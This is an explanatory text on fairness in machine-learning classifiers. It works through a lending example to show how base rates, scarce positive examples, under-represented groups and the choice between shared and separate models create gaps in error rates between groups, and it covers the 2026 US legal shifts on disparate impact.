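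The Guidelines cover employment, but the ratio is easy to calculate for the lender. With one threshold it is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4, which is half the guideline's minimum of 0.8. Accepting a quarter of B's weak records would raise the ratio to 0.8 and total error to 22.4%. Separation gives a ratio of 0.78, just below that minimum. Equal opportunity gives 0.74, with group A disadvantaged.

The guideline is part of disparate-impact doctrine, under which a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. In 2026 the federal government largely turned against this doctrine. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in a June 9 opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had unconstitutionally interpreted the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the main federal law against employment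 discrimination. It applied the same criticism to the Uniform Guidelines. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations. The Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission.

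The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretive portions of the Guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027, with no final rule yet issued. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provisions, though the guidance has been withdrawn. Workers can sue under those provisions even if federal agencies will not, so an employer that stopped checking its selection rates could still face a claim. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) that former agency leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers.

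Group-specific thresholds raise a different legal problem because they treat people differently by group. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on these grounds and on marital status and age. If groups A and B were racial groups, a lower threshold or a special lottery for B would be hard to reconcile with that prohibition, even if it were meant to equalise error rates.

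The government's position in 2026 makes such measures even riskier. The EEOC has withdrawn its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which had protected employers that followed them. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory explains in *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission* that the withdrawal does not make voluntary plans illegal or change the case law, but employers can no longer rely on that protection.

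## How a shortage of positive examples affects what is learned

The lender's scores have been correct in most of the calculations so far. A trained classifier has to estimate scores from past cases, and only 640 of the lender's 10,000 files describe members of group B who repaid. These files are a small share of the data, so they have little influence on a model fitted to everyone. If they are also few in number, the model can't reliably learn what B's repayers have in common. More data of the same kind makes the estimates more reliable but doesn't increase these files' share.

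### A small share of the data

Training usually minimises the average loss over all records, where the loss measures how far a score is from the outcome. In the lender's data, the average is:

average loss = 0.40 × L(A, repaid) + 0.40 × L(A, defaulted) + 0.064 × L(B, repaid) + 0.136 × L(B, defaulted)

Each L is the average loss within one cell, and each weight is the cell's share of the records. If one model can't fit every cell well, training favours the cells with larger weights. Lowering the loss in both of A's cells by 0.01 reduces the overall average by 0.008. Training would make that change even if it raised the loss for B's repayers by 0.1, because that increase adds only 0.0064 to the overall average. Having ten times as many records in every cell would not change the weights.

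In the original example, the small weight does no harm because a credit record means the same thing in both groups. Suppose the lender also learns which applicants pay their rent on time, and that among people with weak credit records, this information is much more useful for judging members of B than members of A.

| Weak record, rent paid on time | Applicants | Repaid | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
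| Group A | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Group B | 300 | 200 | 67% |
| Both groups | 700 | 300 | 43% |

A model that ignores group membership gives all 700 people a score of 43%, and the lender rejects them all, including 200 of B's repayers. With ten times as much data, there would be 3,000 repayers among 7,000 applicants, and the score would still be 43%. That score is correct for the 700 people overall, but it doesn't reflect the difference between the groups.

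### A small number of people

A separate model for group B would give its 300 rent-payers a score of 67% and accept them. But it could learn only from B's files. If the lender had 100 files instead of 10,000, about 20 would come from B, and about three of those would be for people with weak records who paid their rent on time. There is a 7/27, or 26%, chance that at most one of the three repaid, and then the model would reject everyone like them. With all 300 people in the data, the chance of such a mistake is practically zero.

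A group can have few positive examples even if its base rate is close to that of other groups. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias in Skin Cancer Classification* (2026) sorted 17,728 skin images by skin tone and treated pigment-cell growths, a class that includes both moles and melanomas, as the positive outcome. About 16% of the images of the two darkest skin types were positive, compared with 18% of the rest. But the two darkest types had only 223 positive images, eight of them from one type, while the rest had 2,937.

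More records help little if they are all negative. Suppose that only 40 of B's 2,000 applicants had repaid, 20 with strong records and 20 with weak ones, and that 196 of the 1,960 defaulters had strong records. The odds of repayment are then nine times as high with a strong record as with a weak one. By a standard formula, the variance of the logarithm of this ratio is approximately:

1/20 + 1/20 + 1/196 + 1/1,764 = 0.106

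The two cells of repayers make up about 95% of the total. The table shows how the uncertainty changes when there are ten times as many defaulters or ten times as many repayers, with the mix of credit records within each outcome kept the same.

| Repayers in B | Defaulters in B | 95% interval for the ratio of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,960 | 4.8 to 17.0 |
| 40 | 19,600 | 4.8 to 16.8 |
| 400 | 1,960 | 7.0 to 11.5 |

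An extra 17,640 defaulters barely narrow the interval, while 360 extra repayers make it much narrower.

*Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves a general version of this result for datasets in which positives become an ever smaller share of the records as the data grow, while the effects of the features stay fixed. The error in the estimated model then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₁, where N₁ is the number of positives. The total number of records does not appear in the formula. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) had already proved this for logistic regression. A company can therefore discard most of its negatives without losing information, provided that the remaining ones still far outnumber the positives.

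The theorem depends on the total number of positives used to fit a model. In a pooled model, A's repayers also help the model learn how a strong credit record relates to repayment in B, so B's own count matters less. They don't help it learn a pattern found only in B, such as the strong link between rent and repayment. The theorem also applies only when positives are rare. In the lender's actual files, B's smallest cell is the 80 defaulters with strong records, which contributes most of the uncertainty about how credit records relate to repayment in B.

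Having few positives can also bias estimates in one direction. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) describes "rare-events bias", in which logistic regression on a small sample with a low base rate gives probabilities that are too low on average. Adding features makes the problem worse because there are fewer positives for each one. A common rule of thumb is to have 10 to 20 positives per feature, or up to 50 if the program also chooses which features to use. At 10 to 20 per feature, B's 640 repayers would be enough for 32 to 64 features in a separate model, while 40 would be enough for only two to four. Later research suggests that the total sample size and the proportion of positives matter too, so the rule is only a rough guide.

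A shortage of positives also makes unfairness harder to measure. If the true positive rate is 50%, an estimate based on 640 repayers has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. With 30 repayers the margin is 18 points, and with eight it is about 35. With so few cases, an auditor could easily miss a large gap between groups or find one that does not exist.

### Adding repayers until base rates match

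Ma and colleagues analyse how the small weight of B's positives affects equal opportunity. They consider a score that uses people's features but not their group, and they assume that A has the higher base rate. They compare a classifier trained on the original population with one trained after adding positives from B until the groups' base rates match. The added positives have the same mix of features as B's existing positives. They evaluate both classifiers on the original population. A separate theorem in the paper covers unequal group sizes.

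In the lender's original data, the odds of repayment are 4,000/4,000 = 1 in group A and 640/1,360 = 0.47 in group B. The odds ratio (OR) is therefore 2.125. To match A's base rate, B needs 2.125 times as many repayers, or 1,360, so the lender has to add 720.

Among people with a given set of features, suppose there are a repayers from A, b repayers from B and n defaulters. The addition changes the odds of repayment from (a + b)/n to (a + OR × b)/n. If ω is B's share of the repayers with those features, b/(a + b), the odds grow by a factor of 1 + (OR − 1)ω. On the logarithmic scale that Ma and colleagues use, the score therefore rises by:

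log(1 + (OR − 1)ω)

The increase is zero where none of the repayers come from B, and it reaches its maximum, log OR, where all of them do. For the lender's two kinds of applicant, the results are:

| Credit record | B's share of repayers (ω) | Factor applied to the odds | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9% | 1.10 | 80% | 81.5% |
| Weak | 29% | 1.32 | 20% | 24.8% |

Counting gives the same answer. With the added files, there are 1,480 repayers among 5,960 applicants with weak records, which is 24.8%.

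No decision changes, because 24.8% is still well below one half. The lender still accepts 80% of A's repayers and 50% of B's. But the scores are no longer calibrated, since 20% of real applicants with weak records repay, not 24.8%. If B's true base rate were 50% and the lender had lost the files of 720 repayers at random, 24.8% would be the correct score. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction between correcting a distorted sample and deliberately changing the make-up of an accurate one.

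The result is different in the version with rent payments, where B supplies two-thirds of the repayers among applicants with weak records who pay their rent on time. These applicants' odds rise by a factor of 1.75, which raises their score from 43% to 57%, so the lender accepts them. The true positive rate rises from 80% to 82.5% in A and from 50% to 81% in B, so the gap almost disappears. Total errors rise from 2,000 to 2,100, with 200 more in A and 100 fewer in B.

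### When the theorem guarantees a gap

Adding B's positives can only raise scores, so the balanced classifier accepts everyone the original one accepts and perhaps some others. The gap shrinks if those others include a larger fraction of B's positives than of A's. Ma and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the original gap:

gap in true positive rates ≥ κc/(w_A × w_B) × log(1 + (OR − 1)(w_B + κ))

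Here w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all positives, which are 86% and 14% for the lender. The bound depends on these conditions:

- Just below the threshold, B's share of the positives is higher than its overall share by at least κ. For the lender's base rates, "just below" means scores from 32% to 50%.
- Enough positives have scores close to the threshold. There, any interval of width d on the log-odds scale must contain at least a fraction c × d of all positives.
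- After balancing, A's true positive rate is still at least as high as B's.

Suppose κ is 0.3 and c is 0.2. B then supplies at least 44% of the positives just below the threshold. If it supplies exactly that share, and c is also exact, balancing moves about 8% of all positives above the threshold, including 25% of B's positives and 5% of A's. The original classifier must therefore have had a gap of at least 20 percentage points.

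The lender's original data do not meet these conditions, because nobody scores between 32% and 50%. The lender still has a 30-point gap because more of B's repayers have weak records, and adding repayers with the same mix of records does not change that. The rent example illustrates the theorem's mechanism, but it does not formally satisfy the second condition either, because it has so few distinct scores.

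The bound holds for the optimal predictor, so the gap it describes remains even with unlimited data. For a classifier trained on a finite sample, Ma and colleagues subtract an allowance for error. Part of this allowance shrinks as the number of records grows, but more data will not reduce the rest, which depends on how well the chosen type of model can represent the true probabilities.

The theorem assumes that B's positives are concentrated just below the threshold, so it does not show that every group with a low base rate suffers in this way. The size of the guaranteed gap depends heavily on how concentrated those positives are. Before relying on the theorem, a lender would need to check where B's repayers fall in the score distribution.

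### Why a smaller gap can mean a worse classifier

Ma and colleagues test this mechanism in the simulation described earlier, which cuts B's positives from 1,500 to 30 without changing the size of either group. Half of A's 3,000 records are always positive. They fit a logistic regression with 15 features, use a threshold of one half, and repeat each step 200 times. The test data always contain 5,000 people from each cell.

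As B's positives became scarcer, the classifier performed worse overall. The gap in true positive rates grew at first, as the theorem would suggest, but shrank again when very few of B's positives were left. By then, the classifier was missing many positives in both groups.

Cutting group B's positives from 1,500 to 30 leaves group A's records unchanged but reduces the share of positives in the whole training set from 50% to 25.5%. In a correctly fitted model, someone whose features are equally typical of positives and negatives would therefore score 25.5% instead of 50%. If the threshold stays at 50%, it becomes harder to reach for everyone, including members of group A.

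True positive rates can't fall below zero, so the gap between two groups' rates is small when both are close to zero. If a classifier accepts 10% of A's repayers and 6% of B's, the gap is 4 points, but the classifier rejects at least 90% of repayers in both groups. Rejecting every applicant would reduce the gap to zero. An audit that reports only the gap would show this as an improvement, so it should also report each group's true positive rate.

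In another of their simulations, group A had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives, and group B had 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives. Ordinary training produced a gap of 28 percentage points and 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a randomly chosen positive scored higher than a randomly chosen negative 77% of the time. The classifier was better at ranking people than its accuracy suggests, so a lower threshold would probably have improved its decisions on the balanced test data.

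The main simulation combines the effects of a small share and a small number. The small share is probably the more important cause, because even in the most extreme case the pooled model has 1,530 positives, or about 100 per feature. A separate model for B would have only two positives per feature. Repeating the simulation with ten times as many records in every cell would test this directly, since any gap caused by estimation error should shrink.

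### Removing positives from real data

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), Parikh, Petersen and colleagues varied the number of positives in five real datasets: the Adult income data, a Dutch census, crime in American communities, credit in Taiwan, and COMPAS. In one version of each dataset, the groups had equal base rates. In others, they removed half or three-quarters of the positives from the group with the lower base rate. They also removed half of the positive cases among women from a chest X-ray dataset.

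On COMPAS, where the outcome is reoffending, ordinary training gave these results:

| | Equal base rates | Half of one group's positives removed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of separation | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Chance that a positive outranks a negative | 68% | 71% |

Error rates differed between groups almost as much when base rates were equal as when they were very different. However, the gap in positive predictive value grew from 4 to 23 percentage points, even though the model became slightly better at ranking people.

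Much of that growth may have come from the test data, because Parikh and colleagues removed positives from it too. Removing positives at random leaves a fixed rule's true positive rate unchanged but lowers its positive predictive value. If half of B's repayers were removed from the test data, the lender's original rule would accept 160 repayers and the same 80 defaulters, so B's positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 67%.

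In the simulations in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026), changing only the test population's base rates left a fixed classifier's violation of separation at about 0.03 but changed the gap in positive predictive value. On COMPAS, the small change in separation is therefore a better measure of the altered training data's effect than the gap in positive predictive value.

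This effect may look smaller than in Ma and colleagues' simulation partly because Parikh and colleagues chose their threshold using validation data, so it could fall as positives became scarcer. The simulation's threshold stayed at one half. Parikh and colleagues also removed at most three-quarters of a group's positives, compared with up to 98% in the simulation.

With half of the positives removed, the violation of separation under ordinary training ranged from 0.05 on the Dutch census to 0.28 on Adult, with 0.08 on the Taiwanese credit data and 0.20 on the crime data. In the X-ray data, it was 0.10 for fluid in the lungs and 0.09 for an enlarged heart. Some of the violation probably existed before the researchers removed any positives, as it did on COMPAS, so these figures do not measure how much harm the removal caused.

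## How a shortage of records from one group affects what is learned

Group B supplies 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 files. If a fifth of loan applicants belong to B, the group is a minority, but its share of the files is proportionate. If two-fifths do, B is still a minority, and the files under-represent it. A group can also be under-represented without being a minority, as women are in the Adult income data.

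Under-representation comes from how data is collected. Barocas and colleagues mention social media datasets, which can be skewed because groups adopt technology at different rates. Better sampling can correct under-representation, but even a representative sample has fewer records from a minority than from the majority.

### When group size makes no difference

According to the textbook, group size matters when features relate to the outcome differently in each group, but in the lender's groups they relate to it in the same way. If the lender had 5,000 files from each group, 3,500 applicants would have strong credit records and 2,800 of them would repay, so a strong record would still score 80%. Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the textbook, noted the exception for groups that share the same pattern in a 2014 essay, *How big data is unfair*.

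Collecting more files from B would not change any decisions. The gap in true positive rates would not change either, because it comes from the difference in base rates.

When data are limited, records from group A may not make up for a shortage of records from group B, even if repayment depends on income in the same way in both groups. Suppose nearly all of A's applicants had high incomes and nearly all of B's had low ones. A's files would contain little information about people with low incomes, so the program would still need files from B.

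### When the majority's pattern becomes the rule

Suppose that some applicants have no credit history, and that 40% of those in group A and 70% of those in group B would repay. A model that ignores group membership has to give them all the same score. With four members of A for every member of B, the score is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 70% = 46%, which is below the lender's 50% cutoff, so the lender rejects them all. With equal numbers, the score is 55%, and the lender accepts them all. The decision changes when B's share passes one-third, although nobody's chance of repaying has changed.

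The correct score depends on who will apply. If B makes up half of the applicants without a history but only a fifth of the files, the score of 46% is too low because B is underrepresented, and representative files would raise it to 55%. If B is also a fifth of these applicants, 46% is the correct average, and additional representative data will not change it. Out of 1,000 such applicants, rejecting everyone produces 460 errors and accepting everyone produces 540. Accepting the 200 from B and rejecting the 800 from A would reduce the errors to 380, but the lender would have to use group membership to do this.

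Sometimes a feature has opposite meanings in two groups. Barocas and colleagues give the example of the "Nymwars", a controversy over attempts by Google, Facebook and other companies to block users whose uncommon names they presumed to be fake. In some cultures, most people's names come from a small set, so an unusual name is a reason for suspicion. In others, many people have unique names, and a popular name is more likely to be fake. A program that generalises from the majority culture will make many errors about everyone else.

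A feature can also be informative in one group and nearly useless in another. *Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) describes a college that looks for talented applicants partly by counting their advanced science courses. At well-resourced suburban schools, which offer many such courses, taking none is evidence against talent. At poorly resourced city schools, it means little, because talented students may have no advanced courses to take. Talent could be equally common in both groups, and equally predictable with a suitable model for each. But if suburban students are the majority, the single model with the fewest errors will fit them better and penalise city students for not taking courses their schools didn't offer.

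In Morgenstern and Roth's most extreme example, the majority group makes up two-thirds of the population. A single yes-or-no feature always matches the outcome for the majority and is always the opposite of the outcome for the minority. The best rule that ignores group membership is therefore right about everyone in the majority and wrong about everyone in the minority. A rule that used group membership would make no errors, and its decisions about the majority would be the same.

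### What more weight on a small group does

Ma and colleagues give a general account of how group sizes affect scores. Take all the people who share some set of features, and let v be the fraction of them who belong to B. The score is then:

score = (1 − v) × A's success rate + v × B's success rate

Giving B more weight increases v and moves the score towards B's rate. The score therefore rises only where members of B are more likely to succeed than members of A with the same features. The table adds a kind of applicant for which members of B are less likely to succeed than members of A.

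| Applicants | Repayment rate, A and B | Score when B is 20% of the files | Score when B is 50% of the files | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong credit record | 80%, 80% | 80% | 80% | None |
| No credit history | 40%, 70% | 46% | 55% | All now accepted |
| Short credit history | 55%, 35% | 51% | 45% | All now rejected |

More records from a group can therefore reduce its chances of acceptance. The risk is greater when the group has a lower base rate, because its members are then often less likely to succeed than members of A with the same features. As B's applicants with short histories make up a larger share of the files, the lender stops lending to any of them. Its error rate for these applicants falls from 65% to 35%, but those who would have repaid no longer get loans.

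Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about the opposite case, in which being a small part of the data costs group B acceptances. Let α be A's share of the data, which must be above one-half. They compare the optimal predictor for these data with the one for equal group sizes, and show that the original predictor has:

gap in true positive rates ≥ κcc′/(w_A × w_B) × (α − 1/2)

As in the theorem on scarce positive examples, w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all positives, κ and c describe the positives just below the threshold, and A's true positive rate must be at least as high as B's after balancing.

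The new quantity, c′, is the slowest rate at which scores in a range just below the threshold rise, on the log-odds scale, as B's share of the data grows. Because c′ must be positive, everywhere in this range members of B must be more likely to succeed than members of A with the same features. If A supplies 80% of the data, the range runs from 20% to 50%, and giving B more weight must not lower any score between 50% and 80%.

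For applicants without a credit history, c′ is about 1.2. If c′ had that value throughout the range, with κ again 0.3 and c again 0.2, the gap would be at least 18 percentage points for a lender with the original shares of positives. But a group with a lower base rate can meet these conditions only if its members do better than similar members of A near the threshold, despite doing worse on average. The theorem does not show that small groups are rejected too often in general.

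In the simulation that isolates group size, the gap in true positive rates generally grew as the number of training records from group B fell from 3,000 to 60. Accuracy and other measures of overall performance stayed fairly stable, unlike in the simulation with scarce positives.

The model always had 6,000 records for its 15 features, so the gap probably grew because the model fit group A more closely, not because it had too little data overall. Half the people in the test data belonged to group B, yet the overall figures still showed little of the change.

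### One shared model or one for each group

Training a separate model for each group avoids averaging their patterns, but leaves each model with less data. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) defines the benefit of splitting as how much the worst-off group's error falls when the best separate rules replace the best shared one. Among applicants without a credit history, the shared rule that is best for the worst-off group accepts half at random, which gives both groups an error rate of 50%. Separate rules give error rates of 40% in A and 30% in B, so the worst-off group's error falls from 50% to 40%, a benefit of 10 percentage points.

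With unlimited data, training a separate model for each group never harms a group, because its own model could always be identical to the shared one. Separate models help most when the groups have similar features but the same features go with different outcomes. If the groups' features hardly overlap, a flexible shared model can learn a different pattern for each group, and separate models add little.

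Simple models lack the flexibility to fit each group separately. *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017) calls the resulting loss the "cost of coupling". It shows that, for some simple types of classifier and some populations, any single classifier leaves some group with a much larger error than another classifier of the same type would. Decision trees of unlimited size avoid this loss because one tree can contain a separate set of rules for each group.

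Training a separate model for each group can do harm when data are limited. In the table, a separate model for B accepts a given kind of applicant if most of B's files of that kind show repayment, and otherwise rejects them. The figures are expected error rates for future applicants from B.

| Model | Strong records (groups alike) | No credit history (groups differ) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20% | 70% |
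| Separate, 3 files of each kind from B | 26% | 39% |
| Separate, 25 files of each kind from B | 20% | 31% |

With three files of each kind, splitting worsens results by 6 percentage points where the groups are alike and improves them by 31 where they differ. Real groups often differ less than this, so splitting can easily do more harm than good. Wang, Hsu and colleagues prove limits for finite samples that include an allowance for overfitting, or learning from chance patterns in the data. This allowance grows with the complexity of the model and roughly doubles when the smaller group has a quarter as many records.

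A dataset that is large enough overall may contain very few members of some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* discusses a model for predicting acute kidney injury, for which a standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients. A random sample of that size from the available records would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. The smaller groups would have too few patients for separate models, and even a shared model might give imprecise predictions for these groups.

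A compromise is to share part of the model between groups. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) analyses a linear model in which features have the same effects in both groups but each group has its own starting level. The extra error for a group with n_g records, as a fraction of the noise, is roughly 1/n_g + d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the total number of records. If B had 200 of 10,000 records and the model had 15 features, the extra error would be about 0.65% of the noise, compared with about 8% if B had a separate model.

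The compromise works only if the features have the same effects in both groups. A separate starting level moves all of B's scores in the same direction, so it cannot raise the score for applicants with no credit history while lowering it for those with a short one. Rolf and colleagues also found that including group membership as a feature could increase errors for groups with few records, probably because the model had too little data to learn what was specific to those groups.

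*Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) describes a method that trains a separate classifier for each group, compares it with the pooled model and keeps whichever is more accurate for that group. But the comparison also needs data. An error rate of 20% measured on 100 people has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a small group could end up with the worse model by chance.

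Separate models also raise the same legal problem as group-specific thresholds. They can be difficult to use in practice because, according to Hardt's essay, minorities can overlap and there may be no straightforward way to decide who belongs to one.

### How errors fall as records accumulate

Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on its own number of records, n_g, and on the total, n:

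error in group g ≈ σ²/n_g^p + τ²/n^q + δ

The exponents p and q determine how quickly the two parts of the error shrink, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. If each group has a separate model, τ is zero because other groups' records do not help. If group membership is irrelevant to the prediction and the model reflects this, σ is zero and only the total number of records matters.

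The researchers estimated these quantities by training models on samples of different sizes and mixes from five datasets. One task was to sort pictures by whether the subject moves mainly through the air or on land, with animals and vehicles as the two groups. Errors on each group depended almost entirely on the number of pictures from that group. Ten times as many animal pictures would reduce errors on animals by about two-thirds.

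On the Adult income data, ten times as many records from women would shrink the group-specific part of the error for women by only 4%, while ten times as many records in total would shrink the shared part by about 74%.

Such estimates are unreliable, and Rolf and colleagues caution that a range of values can fit the same data. In one experiment, they used the formula to choose the mix of history and fantasy in a training set of 40,000 book reviews. When they repeated this with ten small pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

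The formula also implies that, if groups differ only in size and σ is above zero, error across the whole population is lowest when a minority supplies more than its population share of the records. When p = 1, a group that makes up 20% of the population should supply √0.2/(√0.2 + √0.8), or one-third, of the records. An extra record reduces error more in a group that has few, so even a lender that cared only about its total number of errors might want to over-sample a minority.

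### Group size and pretrained models

Later results show that group size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* tested a model on medical records that include more White patients than Black patients. Given a random patient who developed cancer and a random patient who did not, the model scored the first higher 90.1% of the time among White patients and 87.0% among Black patients. The records also include more men than women, but the figures were 89.2% for men and 90.0% for women, a difference within the margin of error. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found that raising a group's share of intensive-care records did not reliably raise accuracy for that group.

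In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied pretrained models, which learn from one collection of data before someone adapts them with another. They adapted models for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments, keeping the amount of new data fixed and varying one group's share of it from 0% to 100%. For some groups, this made no difference to accuracy. The chest X-ray model, for example, was equally accurate for old patients whether or not the new data included any. For other groups, the fitted trend in accuracy rose by as much as 14 percentage points over the full range.

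The researchers tested whether the groups that benefited were those that had been scarce in the original data, had poor initial accuracy, or had few examples of one outcome. None of these explanations held consistently. How differently the model represented the groups internally was a better predictor. A neural network converts an image or a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, before classifying it. If people with the same outcome have similar representations in both groups, what the model learns from one group carries over to the other.

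One program sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. It could classify digits in a colour missing from the new data, because colour is irrelevant to the task. But when the new data lacked either the digits below five or those above five, the program did much worse on the missing digits.

Alloula and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the group mix can affect accuracy when only the model's final layer is adapted. The limit depends on ε, which measures how far apart the groups' representations are among people with the same outcome, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. Changing the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε more than it changes overall accuracy. The mix can have no effect even when ε is large. Among the lender's repayers, 80% of A and 50% of B have strong records, so ε is 0.3 if the credit record serves as the representation, yet changing the mix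 does not change the lender's decisions.

The pattern also held for two radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing the new data by gender or race had little effect on accuracy, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure added 2 to 3 percentage points. The models may still have been less accurate for some genders or races than for others, because a model's accuracy for a group can be equally low whatever the group's share of the data.

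Hardt's essay anticipated that better learning methods might not close such gaps, because any method that produced a better model from less data would also be used for the general population, which would benefit too. TabPFN is one such method. It is a model for tabular data that was pretrained on millions of artificial datasets and can make predictions for a new task from a small number of real records.

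In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) compared TabPFN with three standard methods. With only 500 records from the Adult data, TabPFN was more accurate and had smaller gaps in selection rates. But smaller selection gaps are weak evidence of better learning about a small group, because base rates in Adult differ between groups. Liu, Khalil and Goel call the improvements in fairness across all the tests "moderate and inconsistent".

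Another experiment simulated under-representation by removing 70% of the women with long working hours from the Adult data and training on 500 of the remaining records. TabPFN's violation of separation was 0.34, compared with 0.29 when it was trained on an unbiased sample of the same size. For a random forest, the violation rose from 0.29 to 0.33, so TabPFN's pretraining did not make up for the missing women.

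## Finding the cause and choosing a remedy

A lender that finds a gap of 30 percentage points between two groups' true positive rates cannot tell from the gap alone whether it comes from base rates, scarce positive examples or too few records. The gap could also arise because the features predict repayment less well in one group than in the other. A remedy for the wrong cause can waste money or reduce accuracy without helping anybody.

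### When the features predict less well for one group

Suppose group B had the same 50% base rate as group A, but credit records were less informative about its members. Half of B's applicants have strong records, and 60% of them repay. The other half have weak records, and 40% repay. B's scores would then cluster around the middle, whereas in the original files they are shifted downwards.

| | Group A | Group B, shifted scores | Group B, bunched scores |
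|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Half at 80%, half at 20% | A fifth at 80%, the rest at 20% | Half at 60%, half at 40% |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5.9% | 40% |
| Error rate | 20% | 20% | 40% |

With shifted scores, the lender rejects a larger share of repayers in B than in A but accepts a smaller share of defaulters. With bunched scores, it makes both errors more often in B.

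This pattern depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 70%, the lender would reject everyone in the bunched group, so both rates would be zero, as they might be in a group with a very low base rate. Looking at the whole distribution of scores is therefore safer than looking at the rates for one threshold.

"Collecting more data" can mean adding people or adding facts about each person. Only new facts would help in either version of B, because the scores are already correct. If bank statements let the lender split the bunched group evenly into people with an 80% chance of repaying and people with a 20% chance, its error rates would match the other group's.

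Some outcomes depend on events that nobody can foresee. If most defaults follow sudden job losses, and members of B hold less secure jobs, B will have a lower base rate of repayment. Nothing in an application will show who is about to be laid off.

In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), a study of American mortgage lending, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson report that widely used credit scores predict default less precisely for historically under-served groups. The main reason is that these groups more often have thin credit files, which contain little borrowing history. Shortcomings of the scoring model, such as its inability to use group membership, matter less. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making the scores equally precise for all groups would roughly halve the disparities in approval rates.

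### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give a general way to separate these causes. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size from one population and training a model on each. For people with the same features and group, the models' errors have three sources:

- Noise is the error of the optimal predictor, which in this definition may use group membership as well as the features.
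- Bias is the extra error that arises when the typical model's decision differs from the optimal one.
- Variance is the extra error that arises because individual models differ from the typical one.

A group's error rate is the sum of these parts, averaged over its members, so the gap between two groups also splits into parts:

gap in error = |gap in noise + gap in bias + gap in variance|

Chen and colleagues prove versions of this formula for error rates, false positive rates, false negative rates and squared errors. For yes-or-no decisions, the exact version weights the terms, because a model that departs from the optimal decision is sometimes right by chance. The table below shows the net effect of each part for applicants without a credit history, 40% of whom repay in group A and 70% in group B.

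| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, shared model | 40% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Group B, shared model | 30% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
| Group B, separate model, 3 files | 30% | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| Group B, separate model, 25 files | 30% | 0% | 1% | 31% |

The shared model follows A's pattern and rejects everyone. More files in the same proportions would not change that, because the extra error in B is bias. A separate model for B removes the bias but introduces variance, which shrinks as B's files accumulate. The remaining 30% error is noise, and only a new feature could reduce it.

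Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can give them equal expected error without new information or added bias or variance. Randomising predictions to equalise error rates works by adding errors. Chen and colleagues consider this unethical in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill patients are, and recommend investing in data first.

Variance is the easiest part to estimate, and the lender can do so by retraining the model on resampled data. Noise and bias are hard to estimate when there are many features. But noise is the same for every model that uses the same features, so it cancels when the lender compares two such models.

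### Learning curves

Chen and colleagues also estimate how much a group would gain from more records. They train models on subsets of different sizes and fit a curve to each group's error:

error ≈ α × n^(−β) + δ

As in the formula of Rolf and colleagues, the first part shrinks as the number of training records, n, grows, and δ remains. Suppose β is one-half and quadrupling B's files from 500 to 2,000 lowers its error from 30% to 26%. Quadrupling them again would lower it to 24%, and no number of files would bring it below 22%. In real data, δ is often hard to estimate because the shrinking part makes up most of the error at the available sample sizes.

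On the Adult income data, Chen and colleagues trained random forests without gender as a feature. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Extending the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and about 8 in false positive rates. The false positive gap was already about 8 points in the model trained on most of the data, so more records of the same kind would hardly change it.

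A second experiment predicted book review ratings from the text of the reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The learning curves suggested that more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate this gap. That is an extrapolation, but it suggests that variance is the main cause.

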